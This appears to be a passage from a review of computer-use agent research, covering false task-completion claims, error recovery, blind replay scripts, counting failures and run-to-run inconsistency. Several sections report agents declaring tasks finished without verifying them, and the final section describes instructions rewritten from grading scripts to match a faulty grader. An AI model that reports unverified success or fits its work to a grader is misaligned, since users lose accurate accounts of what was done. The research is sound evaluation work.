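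In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item. It submitted the return, received the false confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5. The order page would have shown that the return hadn't gone through, but the agent never opened it. The same agent completed the task on the normal site.

False confirmations made up only 16% of the runs, but across the whole benchmark agents usually failed by wrongly declaring the task finished. On the changed sites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. Four of the six agents declared 99% to 100% of their runs finished, so their declarations were almost useless for telling whether a run had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, but more than half of those had failed too.

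Three further agents received only screenshots. They completed far fewer tasks even on the normal sites, a gap that bears on the question of page access, and they also failed differently:

| How the run failed | Text-reading agents | Screenshot-only agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declared the task finished, but a required change was missing | 75% | 42% |
| The agent got stuck, usually repeating one action | 7% | 57% |
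| The agent made the required changes but also changed something it should have left alone | 18% | under 1% |

These shares leave out 432 failed runs that fitted none of the categories, most of which ended without the agent declaring anything. Including them, wrongly finished runs would still make up about 66% of the text-reading agents' failures, down from 75%.

The screenshot-only agents also failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly got stuck, but two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures were runs that it wrongly declared finished. The harness may have caused some of the repetition, as it did in Han's agent, whose clicks landed in the wrong place.

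Text-reading and screenshot-only agents need different fixes. Yin and colleagues expect a higher step limit to help a text-reading agent little, because it usually chooses to stop. It needs to reread the relevant record before stopping. Many screenshot-only agents fail before reaching that stage, and must first find and operate the right control. On this point, the results support the researchers who blame perception.

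The same weakness appears outside this benchmark. According to *OSWorld2.0*, agents on long desktop tasks lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives partway through, guess when they should ask the user, and skip verification. Step-by-step agents could catch these mistakes but often don't, which weakens the claim that looking at the screen before every action is enough. This isn't an argument for planning ahead, because a fixed program that trusted the same false confirmation would also fail.

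### Getting back on course after a mistake

The obstacles in BreakingWeb come from outside the agent, but agents also have to recover from their own errors. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this. They collected 1,500 failed OSWorld runs and had experts find the action that caused each failure. From these runs they built GUI-RobustEval, which has 1,216 test cases. Each test replays a run to some point past the mistake, then gives the agent being tested control of the computer and the record of actions so far.

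| Agent | Success when taking over 1 step after the mistake | 3 steps after | 5 steps after | Noticed the mistake at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Every agent recovered less often the longer the mistake had gone uncorrected. Bu and colleagues suggest that this is because the computer drifts further from the correct state, and because the record fills up with steps taken as if the mistake had never happened, which misleads the agent about what to do next. They also found that agents recovered more easily from a misplaced click than from a bad plan or a wrong belief about their progress.

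Better grounding also helps agents recover from mistakes, because an agent that detects a mistake still has to click the right thing to fix it. GPT-5.1 detected about a third of the mistakes with or without Jedi-7B, a separate model that finds targets on the screen, but it completed more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B.

Most training data contains few such repairs. Human demonstrations mostly show tasks going well, and when people make mistakes, they tend to make different ones from agents and notice them sooner. Bu and colleagues therefore made training data from the agents' own failures. They ran agents on 20,000 practice tasks and looked for more kinds of failure by going back to the points where a run was likely to go wrong. They also restarted failed runs from the mistake, gave the agents advice drawn from other attempts at the same task, and kept the useful steps from the resulting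 repairs.

The resulting model, RoTS-32B, averaged 47.4% on OSWorld and completed 33.8% of tasks in all four runs (its pass^4). OpenCUA-32B, a model of the same size, averaged 34.1% but completed only 15.5% in all four. RoTS-32B's pass^4 was therefore 71% of its average, compared with 45% for OpenCUA-32B. A higher average itself makes repeated success more likely, so recovery training doesn't account for the whole difference.

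A smaller experiment separates the effect more cleanly. Bu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four mixtures of data, each with 100,000 examples:

| Training data | Average success on OSWorld | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without corrections | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Human demonstrations, 10% of them corrections of human mistakes | 16.1% | 8.4% |
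| Human demonstrations, with 10% corrections of agents' mistakes | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| Agents' runs, with 10% corrections of agents' mistakes | 21.4% | 14.1% |

Replacing a tenth of the examples with corrections was enough to raise success by more than a third in all four runs. The corrections had to come from agents, because the model needs to practice on the kind of mistake it will make.

Raising the share of corrections in the data from 10% to 30% lowered average success from 21.4% to 14.8%, which was below the result with no corrections. The full-size models also sometimes spent steps reconsidering work that was already right, and an agent that rechecks every action is slow and unreliable.

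### A script that never looks at the screen

Step-by-step agents may adapt so poorly that a fixed plan loses little by not adapting, but the usual benchmarks are a poor test of this. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's successful runs and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without taking a screenshot.

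| Benchmark | Source model | Blind script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld always start each task from the same state, so a recorded sequence of clicks that worked once will nearly always work again. DigiWorld, which D'Oro and colleagues built, varies the data in its 15 phone apps, their visual design and the starting screen, so the recorded clicks land on the wrong things. Replaying them still completed a few simple tasks, such as logging out, where the button stays in one place.

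They also prove why the script does so well on an unchanging benchmark. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and somebody records k independent runs. The script works if at least one of those runs succeeded, which has the probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A blind script's success rate after k recorded runs equals the agent's pass@k, the chance that at least one of those runs succeeds. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, three recorded runs would produce a working script for 97% of such tasks. With enough runs, a blind script can complete every task that the agent has any chance of completing.

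This is a serious objection to claims about planning that rest on OSWorld or WebArena alone, because a fixed plan faces few surprises there. ActionEngine's best result came after a warm-up on WebArena's own task templates, and the sites did not change afterward. But the objection doesn't apply to every fixed plan. The blind script stores positions on the screen, while ActionEngine's programs look up elements on the page and NOVA's plans have a model find each target during the run. Both should handle a new color scheme or a longer list much better than a recording would.

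The objection also applies to step-by-step agents. A model that has seen solutions to OSWorld tasks in training may repeat them from memory while paying little attention to the screen, and its score would look like evidence that it can adapt. D'Oro and colleagues show that a test without variation couldn't detect this, though they don't show that it has happened.

### Running code until something looks wrong

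Supporters of code reply that an agent can run code by default and hand the task to a model when a check fails. This avoids both running a script blindly and calling a model at every step. ActionEngine's repair stage already works roughly like this.

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) develops the idea furthest. The first time an agent completes a task, such as adding a contact on a phone, PreAct turns the run into a small program made of states, each with something to look for on the screen, and actions that lead from one state to the next. The program stores the name and phone number as variables, so it can add other contacts later. When a similar request arrives, the program checks before each action whether the screen matches the expected state. If it doesn't, the ordinary agent takes over and finishes the task, and its run provides the material for a new program.

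A successful replay carries out its individual steps without calling the model and runs 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent. This saves a lot of time and many model calls for a company that adds contacts all day, and an unexpected dialog no longer makes the run fail.

However, the checks share a weakness with the agents in BreakingWeb. The checks can establish that the next action is possible, but they often can't establish that the last one had the intended effect. In the contact program that Li prints, the check after typing the first name is that the "Last name" field is visible, which is probably true whether or not the typing worked. The final state, "contact saved", doesn't specify anything to look for.

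Li found that a program could run to its last step, leave the task undone, and then fail in the same way each time the system reused it. PreAct therefore tests each new program from a clean start and keeps it only if the benchmark's own grading script confirms the result. Over repeated runs on phone, desktop and web benchmarks, this test produced a small gain on all three, between 1.75 and 2.6 tasks per benchmark. Without it, results got worse as faulty programs accumulated. *EchoPath* (2026) describes another replay system that makes a recorded run available for reuse only after an outside check of its result, even if every click went through. A real phone has no grading script, so outside a benchmark somebody would have to write one or check the result by hand.

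Handing over to the model also works best early, when a check has caught the error immediately and the computer is still nearly in the right state. If a step fails silently and the program continues for five more, the agent has to start from the kind of situation that GUI-RobustEval tests, in which even the best agent in the table above completed only a third of the tasks. A hybrid system therefore has to check the result of each important action, and somebody has to decide which actions are important.

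## Whether miscounting is a failure of sight or of record-keeping

Counting is a convenient test of the three views because every count has a right answer. But the word covers three different tasks. An agent may have to say how many late invoices appear in one screenshot. It may have to scroll through a shopping cart too long for the screen and count every item exactly once. Or it may have to repeat an action an exact number of times, such as pressing a plus button five times.

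Researchers who blame perception would expect better vision to fix miscounts in the single screenshot, where the agent has nothing to remember. Those who want control logic in code would expect a counter and a list to fix the errors with the cart and the plus button, because code can keep a record of what has already been counted. Supporters of step-by-step agents would have the agent check its count against something on the page, such as the "20 items" shown in the cart.

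### Counting shapes in one image

In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on plain images of triangles, squares or circles, outlined in black on a white background. Each image had 1 to 20 of each kind of shape present, with no overlaps. Their test, VLMCountBench, has 200 images with one kind of shape, 200 with two kinds and 200 with all three.

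| Model | One kind of shape | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| GLM-4.5V | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |

The scores give credit for each kind of shape separately. If the best model's errors on the three kinds were independent, it would get all three totals right on only about 9% of the mixed images. According to the paper's abstract, models count reliably when there is only one kind of shape, but that description overstates an accuracy of 60%.

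Most of the errors were small. The best model's answers were off by an average of 4% with one kind of shape and 7% with three. Accuracy fell as kinds were added, but each new kind also brought up to 20 more shapes, which left less empty space. Crowding may therefore explain some of the drop that Guo and colleagues attribute to mixing kinds.

They also told the models to count the left half of the image, then the right half, and add the two. Accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, and the best one dropped from 60% to 47%. This is weak evidence against record-keeping as a remedy, because the prompt allowed only a concise answer with the final totals. Most of the models also ran without written step-by-step reasoning, so they had nowhere to write the subtotals.

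All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores also can't show whether a model miscounts because it fails to tell the shapes apart or because it tells them apart but still gives the wrong number.

### Looking for the count inside the model

A vision-language model turns an image into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces an answer. Without changing the model, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from those activations, such as whether a patch of the image contains a black stone.

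If a simple probe predicts well on new images, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. Researchers prefer simple probes because a complicated one may compute the answer itself. The model may still not use the information, so researchers have to alter the activations and see whether its answer changes.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards. The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones but miscounted every board with 50 or more, often answering 49, 5 or 6. Yet a probe trained only on boards with up to 49 stones found every stone on boards with as many as 120.

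The small model also seemed to encode some information about quantities it couldn't name. When asked whether an image of 50 to 99 stones and a line of text contained equal numbers, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On boards it could count, masking the activations for one to five stones lowered its answer by exactly that many, so it was evidently using the features that the probe had found.

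Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger open-weight model from Alibaba, on six-by-six boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy fell quickly above five stones and was close to zero by 15, but the probe recovered a count that was off by less than 0.1 on average.

Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has the right quantity inside it but fails to turn it into words. For Qwen3-VL, that conclusion goes slightly beyond what the probe shows. The probe gives a yes or no for each patch of the image, and the researchers' code adds up the yeses. So the model can tell the stones apart, but it may never have computed a total. The researchers also made the stones as easy to separate as possible by sizing each one to fill exactly one patch, whereas the rows of a web page don't line up so neatly with patches.

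The result is still hard to explain as a failure of perception, because simple addition outside the model gave the right total when the model's own answer was wrong. Supporters of code propose roughly this approach. Reading the page as text wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Qwen3-VL was much better at counting characters than stones, but it still made mistakes and was often off by one.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that read a model's activations at a single position, the end of the prompt. Because nobody adds up separate detections afterward, the study is better evidence that the model itself has formed a total. It covers four small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and images of one to nine objects. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained one kind of probe to predict the true count, another to predict the count the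 model would state, and a third to predict whether the model would be wrong.

Most of the probes recovered the true count well, and on the largest model they were nearly perfect. They could read the true count in earlier layers than the stated count, which suggests that some of these models represented the right number before they produced a wrong one.

To test cause and effect, El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed one model's activations away from its wrong answer and toward the right one. On one set of images, this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while pushes in random directions had no effect or lowered it. The model's output therefore responds to this direction in its activations. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have found the answer by itself.

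The error probe has a more practical use, because it needs no answer key once trained. When it predicts a mistake, the system tells the model that its count is wrong and asks again. The table shows the case with the largest gain, on synthetic images, and one from CountBench, a set of real images:

| Method | InternVL2-4B, synthetic images | Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 34.6% | 79.9% |
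| Ask again about randomly chosen images | 45.7% | 81.1% |
| Ask again when the probe predicts an error | 50.2% | 88.6% |
| Ask again about every image | 50.9% | 89.0% |

For InternVL2-4B, most of the 15.6-point gain came from asking the model again. Choosing images with the probe mattered far more for Qwen3-VL-8B, which gained only 1.2 points when asked again about the same number of random images. The probe also protected the weakest model, which sometimes got worse when the system questioned all of its answers.

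If a model has the right count internally but loses it on output, retraining the output step should recover it. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) tried this in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*. Their synthetic images contained up to nine colored shapes on a black grid. A probe on the last layer of LLaVA-OneVision predicted the count almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were about 30 points less accurate. Retraining just the output layer of five models raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 points on synthetic images but only 4.5 points on real photographs.

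The probe's near-perfect score may be inflated. The synthetic set repeats the same arrangements of shapes in 24 combinations of shape and color. If versions of the same arrangement appeared in both the probe's training and test data, the probe could have partly recognized arrangements instead of counting. When Alghisi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-OneVision's output layer on different shapes and positions, the model reached 81% on the original set, well below the probe's score.

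Sight also mattered more when the images contained distractions. When the models had to count large magenta circles, adding small red stars lowered average accuracy by 14 points, and adding large red circles lowered it by 23. A screenshot of invoices is closer to this harder case, because the rows an agent has to count look almost the same as the others.

Better vision alone therefore probably won't fix counting in a single image. These models often tell the objects apart in clean images but lose the count later, and in cluttered images they also confuse the objects. None of the experiments covers the models that now lead the computer-use benchmarks, which may be better at both telling objects apart and keeping count.

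### Twenty items in a shopping cart

When a cart extends over several screens, the agent must also keep track of which items it has already seen. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a 20-item cart in a phone shopping app. The agent scrolled for a while, answered 2,657 and stopped after 25 steps. The correct total was 13,186.

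If three items cost 13,186 together, the most expensive must cost at least 4,395. That is more than the agent's entire answer, so this wasn't an addition error. The agent had either never reached that item or badly misread its price.

Chen and colleagues favor the first explanation. In their system, EvoSkill-GUI, the same model reviews each failed run. The review found that the agent had seen only about 13 different items. Successive screens overlapped a great deal, so the agent kept seeing many of the same products. If the three most expensive items were equally likely to be anywhere in the cart, an agent that saw 13 of the 20 items and made no other mistake would answer correctly only 25% of the time.

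The figure of 13 is an estimate by a model that could view at most eight screenshots of the run. Chen and colleagues manually checked 143 such reviews and found 80% of the diagnoses correct. The diagnosis here is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a misread price.

After the first failure, EvoSkill-GUI rewrote the plan that it gives the agent. The new version told the agent to read the number of items from the top of the cart, keep a record of the items it had seen, and continue until it reached either that number or the end of the list. Written as code, with the final check made explicit, it would look like this:

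```
total = read_item_count()            # the cart says 20
seen = {}                            # each item and its price

while True:
    for item, price in read_visible_items():
        seen[item] = price           # a repeated item is stored once
    if len(seen) == total or at_end_of_list():
        break
    scroll_down()

if len(seen) == total:
    answer = sum(sorted(seen.values())[-3:])
else:
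    report("Some items are missing")
```

The agent in the first run would not have passed the last test, because the record had 13 items and the cart had 20. The program would either have kept scrolling or reported a problem.

But EvoSkill-GUI stored the loop as written instructions instead of running it as a program, so the model had to remember the items and apply the stopping test itself. With these instructions, the agent scrolled for 28 steps on its second attempt, failed to count 20 different items and answered 2,657 again. It was free to do so because its prompt included an instruction to use its own judgment if the plan seemed wrong or out of date.

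The third attempt succeeded in 11 steps. By then EvoSkill-GUI had added a note about the earlier failure, which included both an instruction to count every item before answering and the correct answer, 13,186. The agent may have followed the loop this time, but it could equally have copied the number.

The agent had a good plan on its second attempt but did not follow it, although people often have cases like this in mind when they say that agents need a better plan. A written rule such as "stop when you have seen 20 items" still relies on the model's memory, while a program can reject an answer until the record is complete.

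### A counter outside the model

*See and Remember* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents V-GEMS, a web agent that moves record-keeping into a separate tool with two modes. If a user asks for five papers, the tool checks that each paper is new, adds one to the count and ends the search at five. If a user asks how many professors a department lists, the tool keeps the agent going until there is no "Next page" link.

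This should help with the mistake in the shopping cart. Wang and colleagues tested it on 680 questions about live websites, switching the counter and two other components on and off. The second component keeps a list of visited pages so that the agent can go back, and the third calls a vision model when the page's text seems inadequate.

| Other components in use | Average score without the counter | Average score with the counter |
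|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| List of visited pages | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Vision model | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The counter made almost no difference. The one-percentage-point difference amounts to about seven of the 680 questions, which could easily be chance. The list of visited pages and the vision model account for nearly all of the system's improvement over its baseline.

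That isn't strong evidence against counters, however, because the averages cover every question in the test, and many don't require counting. If only one question in twenty did, a one-point overall gain would mean a 20-point gain on the counting questions. Wang and colleagues don't report results for counting questions separately, so the effect on them could be large or nonexistent.

The error analysis found that even with all its components switched on, V-GEMS sometimes reached the right pages but left out part of what the question asked for. A counter can't correct such omissions, because it counts only the items, such as professors, that the model has extracted from the page.

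### What a loop cannot correct

The same limit applies to the cart program. The loop adds up whatever `read_visible_items()` returns, so if that function uses a vision-language model, the program still has all the problems of sight. ActionEngine's comment-counting program likewise depended on the rule that collected the comments.

Suppose the model reads a product as "Blue shirt, M" on one screen and "Blue shirt M" on the next. The program stores two items, so its count can reach 20 when the model has seen only 19 products. The program then stops before the model sees the last one, and the final check passes because the total matches the number at the top of the cart.

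Real duplicates cause the opposite error. If the cart contains two separate entries for the same shirt at the same price, the program stores them once, never reaches 20, and wrongly reports a missing item when it gets to the end of the list. Product names are therefore a poor way to identify rows. A hidden order number or product code is better, but screenshots often don't show one, and even a product code won't distinguish two entries for the same product.

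Scrolling can also skip rows. If each scroll moves the list by slightly more than the height of the screen, one row may be missing between each screenshot and the next. The count would then be too low even if the model read every visible row correctly and the program stored them all. Overlapping the screenshots prevents this but creates more duplicates to recognize.

These mistakes add up over a long list, just as errors do over many steps. If the errors are independent, a model that reads each row correctly 98% of the time has less than a 2% chance of reading 200 rows without a mistake. A counter can't improve those odds, but reading each row twice on overlapping screens might reveal some of the errors.

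Code keeps the record and the stopping rule consistent, and it also leaves a list that a person can inspect. That person couldn't tell what went wrong from the answer 2,657 alone, but could get a hint by comparing a list of 13 products with a cart marked "20 items".

### Repeating an action an exact number of times

Code prevents miscounted clicks, but the cart can still end up with the wrong number of units. A loop that clicks a plus button five times will never click a sixth time. But if the page fails to register one of those clicks while it is loading, the loop will still finish, leaving four units in the cart instead of the five the user wanted.

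A safer program reads the quantity after each click and stops when the field shows 5. This makes the program depend on sight again, but reading one number is far easier than counting the items in a crowded image. When the page shows no running total, the program needs another record. If the task is to send five messages, for example, it could check the Sent folder before sending another.

Failures on real phones suggest that keeping count is only part of the problem. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's MAI-UI Team reviewed every failed run by Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general-purpose Alibaba model, on two sets of phone tasks. In 6.5% of the failures, the main problem was that the agent forgot what it had finished and repeated work or started again. In another 14.3%, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. In 24.7%, it misread the state of the screen, for instance by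 mistaking gray placeholder text for text the user had typed.

A further 9.1% involved scroll wheels, sliders and date pickers. The agent swiped by the same amount each time, overshot the target, swiped back and overshot it again. A program that counted the swipes accurately would do no better, because the agent has to look at the current value and make the next swipe smaller.

The percentages suggest that better screen reading would fix more failures than an external record would, at least for this model on these tasks. They don't measure how often agents get a quantity wrong, because these were ordinary phone tasks.

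The MAI-UI Team's agent, Qwen-UI-Agent, can send several actions in one reply. About 40% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified came in such batches, which averaged 3.1 actions each. Batching is efficient for a task like pressing a button three times, but the agent doesn't see the screen until the batch ends. If the second press fails, it can find out only by checking the result afterward.

### How to tell the two causes apart

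The shopping-cart run can't settle the dispute, because the same model read the prices, remembered the items and decided when to stop. An experiment would have to separate these jobs. Researchers could give agents the same set of carts in four conditions:

| What reads each screen | The model keeps the record | Code keeps the record |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a screenshot | The ordinary agent | Still fails if the problem is sight |
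| Software that supplies the exact text of the visible rows | Still fails if the problem is record-keeping | Should succeed every time |

In the first round, a fixed script should do the scrolling, so that every agent sees all the rows with the same overlaps. The two causes would then show up as differences between the table's rows and between its columns. In the second round, the agents would scroll for themselves and decide when to stop. Any further drop would come from agents not seeing every row, which may well have been the main problem in Chen and colleagues' example.

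The supplied text should cover only the visible rows. If the agent received the whole cart at once, it would no longer need to scroll or remember anything, and the experiment couldn't separate that advantage from the advantage of being given the text. The carts should also vary in length and include some identical products. The researchers should save the list of items recorded at each screen, because the total can be correct even when the agent has missed one item and counted another twice.

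A smaller version of this test would work for single images. The researchers would ask a model to mark the position of every late invoice and, separately, to state how many there are. Code would count the marks. If the marks are right but the stated number is wrong, the model can see the invoices but needs help counting them. If some late invoices are unmarked, the model has missed them, and more careful counting would not help.

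## Why the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next

Many agents complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Agent S3 with GPT-5, for example, completed about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so its results were mixed on about 42% of tasks.

In their April 2026 reliability study, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested four possible causes: random word choice by the model, small differences in the computer's environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes in strategy between runs. Most of the tests used three runs per task, so the results below compare the average success rate with pass^3.

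The gap between the average success rate over three runs and pass^3, the share of tasks that succeed on all three, is a useful measure of inconsistency because it is zero when every task either always succeeds or always fails. A change that makes an agent better at its tasks can raise pass^3 without narrowing the gap. With three runs, the share of tasks with mixed results is always between 1.5 and 3 times the gap.

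### Random word choice

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Lowering the temperature, T, shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token, and at a temperature setting of 0 the software always picks that token. One different token in an agent's reply can change which coordinate it clicks or which menu it opens.

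Even at temperature 0, a model can give different replies to the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference in rounding can change which one the model picks.

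The AI company Thinking Machines measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Batch-invariant inference fixes this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but it is slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

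Many studies that use temperature 0 don't take this second step. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that a coding agent at temperature 0 changed its result on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) between two runs. *ContractBench* (2026) also controlled the clock and every random element of its test environment. Agents' results still varied, mostly on eight of its 33 tasks, where they had to act under tight time or request limits. The paper attributes this variation to the agents' strategies, but small numerical differences on the server may have started it.

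### Making the model deterministic

GPT-5 requires a temperature of 1, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested deterministic decoding on three smaller open models. They combined temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference. In another test, they also had the model write a plan once and reused that plan on every run.

| Model | Setting | Average success | Success in all three runs | Net change in dependable tasks |
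|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary sampling | 0.329 | 0.222 | |
| | Deterministic | 0.293 | 0.166 | −20 |
| | Deterministic, one reused plan | 0.313 | 0.219 | −1 |
| OpenCUA | Ordinary sampling | 0.226 | 0.125 | |
| | Deterministic | 0.259 | 0.180 | +20 |
| | Deterministic, one reused plan | 0.262 | 0.188 | +23 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 0.253 | 0.152 | |
| | Deterministic | 0.290 | 0.205 | +19 |
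| | Deterministic, one reused plan | 0.264 | 0.169 | +14 |

The last column gives the tasks gained minus the tasks lost, the difference used in McNemar's test. All changes of 19 tasks or more are statistically significant. The published gain of 14 for UI-TARS doesn't fit the rest of its row, because a rise from 0.152 to 0.169 on 361 tasks is a net gain of only about six.

Deterministic decoding helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen, perhaps because a random choice sometimes gets Qwen past a screen where its preferred action doesn't work. Much of the benefit for OpenCUA and UI-TARS was a higher average success rate. The gap between average success and pass^3 narrowed only from 0.101 to 0.079 for OpenCUA and from 0.101 to 0.085 for UI-TARS, and it widened from 0.107 to 0.127 for Qwen.

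Those gaps mean at least 12% of tasks for OpenCUA, 13% for UI-TARS and 19% for Qwen still succeeded on some runs and failed on others. A deterministic model gives the same reply to the same input, so the remaining differences must have started outside the model, most likely on the screen. The Qwen agent also used a separate grounding model, which may have added variation.

### What the reused plan tested

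Adding the reused plan to deterministic decoding did little to make the agents more consistent. It restored Qwen's pass^3 almost to its original level, hardly changed OpenCUA's, and removed most of the gain that deterministic decoding had given UI-TARS.

This is weak evidence about control logic in code, because the plan was prose. The model looked at the first screenshot and wrote a numbered list of steps. On later runs, the same model read the list, looked at each new screen and chose every action. It was prompted to follow the plan closely but adapt it to the screen when necessary. No program enforced the order of steps, kept count or decided when to stop.

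The experiment therefore tested a reminder, much like the one Shahnovsky and Dror gave their WebArena agent. A small model can misread or ignore such a list. It may also have written a bad plan, and reusing a bad plan makes failure more consistent.

### Small differences on the screen

Resetting a virtual machine restores its files but doesn't produce an identical screenshot. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared clean resets one minute apart and found that the first screens already differed. The clock may have changed, a notification may have appeared, or the computer may have drawn the edges of letters slightly differently. Later in the run, a page may load more slowly or another window may take keyboard focus.

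Each new screenshot affects the next action, so a small difference between runs can grow. In one pair of runs, the agent took the same first four steps, chose differently at the fifth, and ended with opposite scores.

Yang and colleagues ran six models three times each on 361 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks scored zero on at least one run and above zero on another, including 12.4% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures combine the effects of the environment with any randomness in the models.

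This variation also makes it hard for developers to tell whether a change to their software helped. Yang and colleagues built a system that edits an agent's harness and keeps the edits that improve its results. The original harness scored 38.6%. The final harness scored 43.1% when the system evaluated each edit with one run per task, and 50.9% when it used three.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested larger visual differences by changing the wallpaper, cursor size, icon style, time zone and the position of the dock, the bar that holds the program icons. They then combined one ordinary run with one run on each of two altered desktops and compared the result with three ordinary runs.

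| Model | Three ordinary runs, pass^3 | One ordinary and two altered, pass^3 | Net change in dependable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.557 | −20 |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 0.454 | 0.416 | −10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.355 | −1 |

Only Claude's drop is statistically significant. Its average success fell by 2.7 points and its pass^3 by 5.5, so the changes affected consistency more than ability. Kimi was already so inconsistent on the ordinary desktop that the changes may not have been able to make it much worse. The changes didn't affect how the programs worked, though moving the dock also moved its icons.

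Timing may matter more than appearance. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks at each of two speeds. An ordinary system takes two or three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, which gives the program time to respond. The fast system takes 2 to 28 milliseconds.

Two tasks had mixed results at the ordinary speed and five at the fast speed, a difference that could easily be chance. The typical difference between an agent's shortest and longest attempts at the same task also rose, from one batch of actions to two. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog, but the next screenshot came too early to show it, and the dialog appeared only in the following screenshot, 5.8 seconds later. This shows that timing alone can change what the agent sees on the same computer. Han's repair, which waited for the page to settle,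 addresses this problem without a new model or a new plan.

### Instructions with more than one reading

Suppose a user asks an agent to make Times New Roman the default font. The user could mean the default for this document or for every new document. If the agent interprets the request differently from one run to the next, its results will vary even if it carries out each interpretation perfectly.

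Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite all 361 instructions to remove such ambiguities. In separate tests, they let agents retry a failed task up to five times. One group was told only that the attempt had failed, while the other received feedback from a model that played the user and explained what was wrong. Each cell below gives average success, then success in all three runs.

| Setting | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
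|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.576, 0.454 | 0.702, 0.612 | 0.508, 0.357 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.681, 0.576 | 0.731, 0.673 | 0.555, 0.382 |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 0.645, 0.557 | 0.732, 0.668 | 0.623, 0.496 |
| Retries with an explanation | 0.730, 0.632 | 0.774, 0.706 | 0.727, 0.634 |

Clarified instructions raised pass^3 for every model, but mostly because the agents completed more tasks. The gap between average success and pass^3 narrowed only from 0.122 to 0.105 for GPT-5. It narrowed by about a third for Claude, from 0.090 to 0.058, and widened for Kimi, from 0.151 to 0.173. Ambiguity is clearly a cause of failure in these tests, but it seems to be a large cause of inconsistency only for Claude.

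The rewritten instructions also contained information that no ordinary user would supply. GPT-5 wrote them after reading the script that grades the task, so it could add the exact file names and formats the script checks. In one task, an agent had to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet. Its success rate rose from 0% to 100% with a new instruction that named the file, linked to his Google Scholar page and explained how to choose his top paper.

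Sometimes the rewriting changed the task to match a faulty grader. One user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the grading script accepts only documents with exactly three entries, so the clarified instruction specified three. Agents then succeeded in all three runs, up from none, but they listed fewer machines than the user had requested.
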